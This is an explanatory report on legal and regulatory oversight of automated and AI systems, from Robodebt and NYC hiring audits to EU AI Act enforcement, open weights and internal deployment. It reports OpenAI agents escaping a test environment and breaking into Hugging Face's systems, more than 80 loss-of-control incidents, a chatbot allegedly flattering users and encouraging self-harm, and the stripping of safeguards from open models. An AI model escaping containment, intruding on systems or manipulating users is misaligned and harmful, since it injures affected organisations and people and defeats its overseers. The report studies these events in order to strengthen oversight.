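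A class action, in which many people sue together, began on the day the minister announced the end of averaging. The government settled it a year later. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the settlement's value of A$1.8 billion reflected the size of the scheme more than the redress people received. Most of that sum was refunds and cancelled debts. The compensation on top of these was A$112 million, or less than A$300 a person on average. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after new evidence about what officials had known led to an appeal.

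That evidence came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel testimony and documents. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found it "disheartening" that the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal work had not hindered the scheme. The report concluded that the right to individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

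The commission recommended that departments tell people when they automate decisions and provide a clear path to review. It also wanted significant first-level tribunal rulings published, a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman, and a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations and accepted all of them, in full or in principle. Publishing rulings costs little and might have helped most in 2017, because anyone with an averaged debt could then have cited Carney's decision.

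### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019. It made many repay all their childcare benefits over small paperwork mistakes. A learning algorithm helped choose whom to check and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

One of the authority's lawyers warned in 2017 that it had acted wrongly, and an August 2017 report by the National Ombudsman called for compensation for a group of more than 200 families. But the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, kept upholding the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament continued to press the matter. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry found "unprecedented injustice".

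In January 2023, the Dutch data protection authority opened a department to coordinate the oversight of algorithms. The department publishes regular reports on risks and helps regulators work together, but the authority gained no new general power to impose bans or fines when it opened. The government also runs a public register of its algorithms. Agencies had listed hundreds by 2025, though no general law required them to. Dutch supervisors are due to gain stronger powers under the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI.

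### Eight states against OpenAI

People harmed by a chatbot may have only a long conversation and no clear way to show what it did to them, whereas Robodebt's victims had a letter demanding a specific sum. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over harms to ChatGPT's users, each in their own state's courts. A state's attorney general can sue in the public interest, so the people harmed do not each have to find a lawyer.

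Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states also object to OpenAI's "cyberhacking agents", according to the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). California sued separately in November over an attack by such agents.

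OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the company had introduced a version for teenagers in August. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could still include a small group who spend hours a day, and these are the users the states are worried about.

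The states are using consumer protection laws, which generally let them seek penalties for misleading claims without proving that a product caused a particular injury. To win on deception, they will still have to show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading. A bereaved family suing for damages has a harder task, because a person in crisis is under many influences and the company can point to any of them.

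Unlike a voluntary auditor, a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and test results, and can have executives questioned under oath. METR, by contrast, had to agree with Anthropic on what it could see and publish. A court can also impose penalties, award damages, order a company to change its product, and punish it if it disobeys.

Some of the states' demands would stretch a court's expertise. The states want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. There is no accepted test for this, so a judge would have to rely on expert witnesses who disagree. The judge might appoint outside evaluators and order OpenAI to give them access.

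The states' case against Meta suggests what states might achieve by suing, and how long it might take. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its social media platforms. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The measures bound only Meta, though it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI similarly asks for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company".

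### Europe drops its AI liability law

European claimants will get less help than the European Commission once proposed. Bauer notes that the Commission dropped the proposed AI Liability Directive from its work programme in February 2025, and that no successor is planned. The directive would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the directive.

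EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. According to Bauer, the directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient could use it if a faulty triage tool sent them home and their health suffered. The loan applicant with the bankrupt namesake would have to rely on data protection law or ordinary national liability rules instead.

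### Deterrence and delay

Liability can prevent harm without anyone going to court, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. This incentive weakens when victims rarely recover their losses. Suppose a fault would do $1 million of damage and fixing it costs $100,000. If victims recover their losses in only one case out of 20, the company can expect to pay $50,000, so it saves money by leaving the fault alone. Penalties and punitive damages can raise the expected payment above the cost of the fix, provided the company can pay them. Bauer points out that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, which could leave a small developer with only its own funds to meet a large claim.

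Courts are also better at returning money than at repairing other harm. Australia could refund wrongly collected debts, but even a quick court victory could not have helped anyone who had already died. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Judges can sometimes act sooner by ordering a company to stop a practice until the trial is over. To get such an order, a claimant usually has to show early that the case is strong and that waiting would cause serious harm. In AI cases, much of the evidence for both is likely to be in the company's records, which the claimant may not see until months into the case.

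## Public regulators and their powers to enforce

Unlike a claimant in court, a public regulator can often demand a company's records before anyone is hurt. It can also act on behalf of everyone a system affects, whereas the tribunal that ruled on a single Robodebt debt could not.

A regulator can start by requesting information, then inspect the system or the company, order changes, impose a fine and finally take the system off the market. Each step burdens the company more and requires stronger evidence, because the company can challenge the decision in court. Requests for information get the least press attention, but a regulator that can't get information seldom finds violations.

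### Europe's ladder

The European Union has one of the most complete sets of escalating enforcement powers for frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

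The Commission can start by demanding documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and to warn of the fines for a misleading answer. The AI Office can then evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. It can also do so to investigate a large-scale risk, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts for these evaluations and request access to the source code.

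*Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined. Before the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk, it needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about the EU as a whole, so an alarming news story alone is not enough. A developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

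The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could have to pay up to €900 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the developer's side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

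The same maximum fine applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses access to a model. This is sensible, because a developer would otherwise have a reason to hide evidence of a serious breach and accept the smaller fine.

American states have fewer levels of enforcement and much smaller fines. The table includes New York City's law on hiring software, the best-studied of these rules.

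| Rule | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
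| New York City's Local Law 144 | City consumer and worker protection agency | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for each later one |

SB 53 gives California no power to recall a model, but the state can still ask a judge to order changes under its general consumer laws. Regulators have used older laws this way against AI. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition to watch customers, after its system had wrongly flagged people as likely shoplifters. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, but it wanted its Italian users back, so it added clearer privacy notices and a check on users' ages and restored the service four weeks later.

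### When a fine deters

As with compensation, a fine deters only if the company can expect to pay more than it gains. If p is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a breach, F is the fine and G is the gain from breaking the rule, the condition is

p × F > G.

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a month of legally required safety tests. A maximum fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it even if the regulator caught every breach. A maximum fine of $900 million would deter it if the chance of punishment were above about 11% and the regulator imposed the full amount. Regulators seldom do, so in practice the chance would have to be higher.

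The same reasoning applies to accidents, where the gain is the money saved on precautions. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million to cut the chance of a punishable escape from a test environment from 10% to 2%. If such an escape were sure to be fined $1 million, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected fines by only $80,000. With a $900 million fine, the reduction would be $72 million.

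The condition leaves out, among other things, damage to a company's reputation, which the company may fear more than the fine. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which the US workplace safety agency named employers that had committed serious violations. One press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry by about as much as 210 inspections. But bad publicity works only if customers or neighbours understand the violation, and few people would understand a missing bias audit as readily as most understand a fall from an unsafe scaffold.

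The condition also assumes that the company knows it is breaking the rule. An employer that wrongly believes its hiring software is exempt will not take the fine into account. Raising fines for honest mistakes may do harm, because it gives companies a reason to hide the mistakes they discover. The condition also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the manager who skips the tests may get a bonus for the early release, while shareholders pay the fine three years later.

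### Hiring software in New York City

Few violations of New York City's Local Law 144 are detected, and the fines are low. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify the people the tools assess.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with that law, though it may have broken others.

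In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found audits from 18 and notices from 13. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have decided that the law does not apply. The city's rules cover only tools whose output counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a person's conclusion, and each employer judges whether its own tool qualifies. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true for a given employer, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

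In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Marissa Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 published audits and pointed to weaknesses in the data and in the measures the law prescribes. The city lets an auditor pool data from several employers, so an audit may reveal little about any one of them. The city also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is statistically understandable but leaves small groups without a figure.

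The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. In an audit published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and reviewed companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had received only two complaints about AI hiring tools in that period. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about one, the operators sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

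The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one potential violation. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If the agency's one case was among the 17, the agency caught about 6% of them.

The maximum fine for a single first violation is $500, so these figures give a rough expected penalty of $500/17, or about $29, for an employer under review. Most employers never come under review, and the last column of the table assumes that one in 100 does.

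| What the city charges | Maximum fine | Expected fine if the city reviews the employer | Expected fine if it reviews one employer in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One first violation | $500 | $29 | $0.29 |
| A violation on each of 250 working days | $374,000 | $22,000 | $220 |

The second row matters because the law counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation. An employer that breaks the law for a year could in theory owe $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 249. If an audit costs $10,000, buying one would save money for an employer that knew a review was coming, but not for an employer with a one-in-100 chance of review.

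The estimate is crude. The 17 were only potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. The 32 companies were not a random sample, and the auditors may have applied a stricter reading of the law. The cost of an audit also understates what an employer gains by staying silent, because a published ratio of 0.5 could help a rejected applicant sue. But the weakness is so large that these caveats hardly change the conclusion. With daily fines, the city would have to review about one employer in 19 each year and catch half of all violations to make a $10,000 audit worth buying.

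DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency committed to adopting most of the audit's 13 recommendations. The New York City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The study may help the council write a better law, but it doesn't add any inspections.

In Illinois, by contrast, the Human Rights Act has since 1 January 2026 required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibited discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer there can't comply just by publishing a bad result. Applicants learn from the notice that AI is involved, but not whether it treated them fairly.

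### Inspections that reduced injuries

Despite the example of New York, there is good evidence from workplace safety that enforcement can work. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, examined inspections in California. The state's safety agency had chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries at random, so the researchers could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not.

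Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers estimated that each inspection saved employers and workers roughly $355,000 over five years. They found no detectable harm to jobs, sales, credit ratings or the companies' survival, though a study of this size could have missed a small effect.

Random selection makes these results much more convincing than those of an ordinary comparison. Agencies usually inspect workplaces after an accident or a complaint. Injuries at these workplaces may then fall because the previous year was unusually bad, and a study that ignored this would attribute the drop to the inspections.

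A later study by the same three economists, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), found a similar effect for randomly assigned federal inspections. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The agency could have prevented about twice as many by sending inspectors where it expected them to prevent the most injuries.

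AI regulators could easily copy the method. New York City could draw employers at random, including those that have published nothing, and ask each one what software it uses. Random checks suit hiring tools particularly well because applicants rarely know enough to complain. A year later, the city could compare the inspected employers with the rest to learn whether its inspections had any effect.

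But the results may not carry over to AI. A safety inspector can see that a machine has no guard, and the employer can fit one the same week, whereas an inspector of hiring software needs data on thousands of applicants and may have to argue about which comparison is fair. California also had workers' compensation records, which let the researchers count injuries at every workplace, but nobody keeps a similar record of people whom software wrongly rejected.

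### After the break-in at Hugging Face

The hardest recent case for regulators began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. No single authority was clearly responsible for handling such an event, and the first detailed outside account came from people with no legal powers.

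Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. Two of them work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of their work. They reported that, except where noted, it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

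The investigators' scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI had investigated the matter, and its plans to prevent a repeat. They could therefore explain how the agents had behaved, but could not judge whether OpenAI's fixes would work. A regulator is well suited to that task because it can return in six months and check.

Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that called on OpenAI to be more open about the incident (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). California went further. It announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

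On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and some redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out.

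OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It cited its technical report, the independent investigation, stronger safeguards and its notices to the organisations affected. No court has yet assessed either side's account.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But the state also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public, and a court might count those violations by how many people the misleading statements reached. In an earlier case over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California's courts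 fined Johnson & Johnson $1,250 per violation, for a total of $302 million.

Both main claims rest on laws much older than SB 53. One prohibits unfair business practices, and the other lets the state act against a "public nuisance", a danger to the whole community. Old, broad laws can cover events that nobody foresaw, but judges may refuse to apply them so widely. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had extended nuisance law too far.

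### Is a test beyond the law's reach?

The Commission's new powers began about three weeks after the break-in. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that by early September the Commission had used them to question selected developers, whom it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents entered other organisations' systems. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

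The requests cover the security of test environments, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the AI Office's Scientific Panel also held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI's announcement.

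The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Legislators exempted this work because a developer cannot show that a model meets every requirement while still finding out what the model does, and because rules that applied to every experiment would burden universities as well as large companies. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission can do nothing about them under the Act.

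The Commission's best reply is probably in the Act's rules for the most advanced models, which require developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Anyone who reads the exemption broadly has to explain why these rules mention development. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

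City & State Pennsylvania reports that OpenAI was testing both its GPT-5.6 Sol model and "an even more capable" pre-release model. If one of them was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI will find it harder to describe the test as pre-release, which may also help the Commission.

Another argument for the Commission seems weaker. It is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", and Hugging Face is a real-world setting. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan a trial involving Hugging Face.

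The duties on developers began to apply a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The break-in happened during that year. A court may therefore have to decide whether the Commission can punish a breach that ended before its powers began, or only a failure to fix the problem afterwards.

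If the exemption holds, the Commission could fine a developer for weak safeguards on a model it sells in Europe, but not for a test in which an unreleased model attacks a European company. Laws on computer crime and data protection would still apply, though they were written for human intruders and leaked records. California's two claims avoid this problem because they do not depend on whether the model was on the market.

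### Forty people in Brussels

An agency also needs people who can understand the answers to its questions. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

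Forty people can still do a fair amount. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. At that rate, a team of ten could examine about four companies at once. But METR was answering a single question with the company's cooperation. The safety unit has to cover many risks, and any finding that leads to a fine must withstand a legal challenge from a developer that can hire as many lawyers as it likes.

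The Scientific Panel adds expertise, but its members have other jobs and the pool is small. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, is on the panel. Few people know the case better, which is useful, but the Commission may have to ask a panel member to judge evidence that they helped produce. Members declare their interests, which lets the Commission decide when one of them should stay out of a case.

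Even with more staff, regulators would still depend on what companies tell them. California learned of the 80 incidents from OpenAI, and accuses the company of withholding the details. A State Comptroller's audit found in August 2026 that New York City similarly relies on its own agencies to report what AI tools they use. City & State New York (2026) quotes the city's reply that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, which is good news but doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

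Regulators can reduce this dependence by getting the same information from several sources. When two accounts of the same test disagree, even a small agency can tell what to investigate. Besides reports from whistleblowers, the AI Office now takes complaints from companies that build products on developers' models. Illinois's compulsory audits should also help if the state can read them in full.

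### Jobs in industry and pressure from above

People who understand frontier models can earn far more at a developer than at a public agency, so many regulators will later work for companies they supervised. In a 2016 study of cancer-drug reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad found that 15 of the 26 who left the agency later worked or consulted for the drug industry.

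It's less clear how much officials' moves to private firms distort their decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, which looks like capture. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their enforcement cases. A lawyer who wins hard cases is worth more to a firm that defends clients against the regulator.

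Frontier AI may be closer to the first case. AI specialists at a regulator have only a few developers to choose from if they leave, and may hope to join one that the agency is investigating. A cooling-off period like the one proposed for auditors would help, but it would make the agency less attractive to the experts it most needs, unless the agency paid them during the wait.

Politicians can also weaken a regulator without changing its powers. Soares describes pressure from the Trump administration over the EU's digital rules. In December 2025, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the country. An official deciding whether to fine an American AI developer will know about that. Trump also put pressure on American states that month by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force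 to challenge their AI laws in court.

This kind of pressure is hard to measure because an agency that gives in rarely announces it. It can instead ask for more documents or keep assessing the ones it has. The Commission may have good reasons for taking until January to decide about OpenAI and Anthropic, since a badly prepared case would probably fail in court. If it had to decide by a fixed date whether to open proceedings, and publish its reasons if it decided not to, outsiders could more easily tell whether officials were preparing a case carefully or had dropped it.

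## Uses and systems that oversight bodies cannot reach

For some uses of AI, an overseer has nobody to ask, or no legal right to an answer. The European Commission, by contrast, knows where to send its questions about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. When people use ChatGPT, every request passes through OpenAI's systems, so the company can log it, refuse it or close the account. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't see how it is used or repair its faults. The Commission can ask a developer to recall a model, but a recall would not remove the copies people already have.

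Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but others can train it further on examples in which it complies. According to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China, removing the safeguards from the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. The report also cites an American developer's finding that this model builds complete cyberattack programs about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which was judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

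A developer's best chance to limit the danger is therefore before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to do this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the 57-point increase over Kimi K3. Someone with their own hacking data could probably train some of the missing skill back in, or switch to a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%.

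Most people who download these models have ordinary reasons. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the House investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. American firms choose such models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

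The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, compare this with the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. A model is harder for an inspector to trace than a radio on a mast, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where it came from.

The chairmen want products to come with an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside them, and want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The list would help a bank know what it is buying, but it wouldn't help against criminals. The House report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek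 model.

In a July letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committee chairmen recognised that Chinese open models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation. Their report recommends building American open-weight models. These would address concerns about dependence on China, but nobody could recall them after release either.

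Open weights can also make oversight easier. A hospital could run its triage tool on its own computers, keeping patient records in the building. It could also keep using the exact version it had tested, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change the model overnight. Researchers can study an open model without asking permission, and the developer can't cut off their access if it dislikes what they publish, whereas Anthropic could do that to METR when METR works inside the company.

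A ban on all open weights would give up these benefits, which are large for most models, to prevent harms that few models could cause. The case for publishing is weaker when a model would give attackers an ability they cannot get elsewhere, because published weights cannot be taken back. A developer that waits can still publish them a year later if its fears prove exaggerated.

### Models that developers use themselves

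Internal use means a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A government review that started 30 days before the announcement would have missed at least the first 12 days of internal use.

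The internal version of a model can be more dangerous than the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes models that comply with any request and can read the company's private code and start training runs. Internal versions also have no customers to complain if something goes wrong.

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model do little about its internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a report on a new model until then. Both laws also require large developers to review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and to send the state a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every quarter.

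Neither law defines "extensively". The state receives summaries instead of the underlying test results, and has no independent way to check the summaries. New York will also require large developers to register, but registration won't identify the models they are running.

According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is unsettled whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use. The argument that it does starts from the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". If a developer builds a general-purpose model into such a system, then under the Act's preamble the model should count as being on the market. The opposing argument relies on the exemption for research and testing, which may also protect OpenAI and Anthropic in the case of their agents' break-ins. Even if the Act applies, *Internal Deployment Gaps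 in AI Regulation* notes that a developer must provide a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks only when it places the model on the market. Until then, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures.

Reviews tied to a date also work badly inside a company, where there may be no such date. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, trains it on the company's own code in February, and by March has connected it to other models and let it run experiments. No single change seems large enough to require a new assessment, but the March system can do much more than the model assessed in January.

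For this reason, some evaluators now assess the company as a whole. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to examine the risk of losing control of AI at each developer "as an entity". After a trial with four companies, METR judged in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodic company assessments were much more promising than tests of one model at its release for risks from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). A test of the model alone can't show whether the company limits the model's access and reads every alarm, and the same model may be fairly safe in a company that does both but dangerous in one that does neither.

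In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving evaluators access like an employee's so they can continuously examine how an AI company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. In a trial in March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues recognise that such access can expose trade secrets and take up staff time. They suggest supervising evaluators and limiting what evaluators can take off the premises. They also want serious problems that a company leaves unresolved to go to its board and, eventually, to a government body.

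### Military and intelligence uses

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that organisations sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies. If a police force uses a military system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use.

Legislators had a legal reason for the exclusion, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Secrecy also has a practical purpose, since published test results could show an enemy how to fool a system. But inspectors with security clearance could keep the results secret, so secrecy alone does not justify ruling out independent inspection.

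The Office of Management and Budget's rules for high-impact AI also leave out national security systems. The main American policy on autonomous weapons has been Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

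In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, it requires the Secretary of War to update the weapons directive. The summary does not specify which existing reviews should survive. The memorandum replaces one by President Biden, which came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and required agencies to assess the risks of others. The new memorandum requires systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and makes commanders and agency heads accountable through the chain of command.

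It also tells agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on. A commander in battle has good reason to want this, but it also means that a developer who discovers that its model misidentifies targets can only warn the military and wait for permission to fix it.

Some outside checks remain. Military lawyers review new weapons under the laws of war, inspectors general investigate complaints, and committees of Congress can hold closed hearings and cut off money. These bodies can see secrets that a private auditor can't. But they depend heavily on what the military tells them, and the public can rarely judge how well they work. The Pentagon's findings on the Minab strike, for instance, were still unpublished in late November.

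### Harm that crosses borders

Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model and an American start-up turns it into a debt-collection agent. A lender in Kenya uses the agent, and it threatens the wrong person. Kenya's regulator can question the lender, but the start-up's logs are in the United States, the people who trained the model are in China, and neither company has to answer a Kenyan official.

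A large market gives a regulator more influence. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that sell in the EU, and foreign systems whose output people use there. A developer that wants European customers has a reason to cooperate, while losing access to Kenya's market would cost it far less. But if the developer has no offices or money in Europe, the European Commission may be unable to collect a fine.

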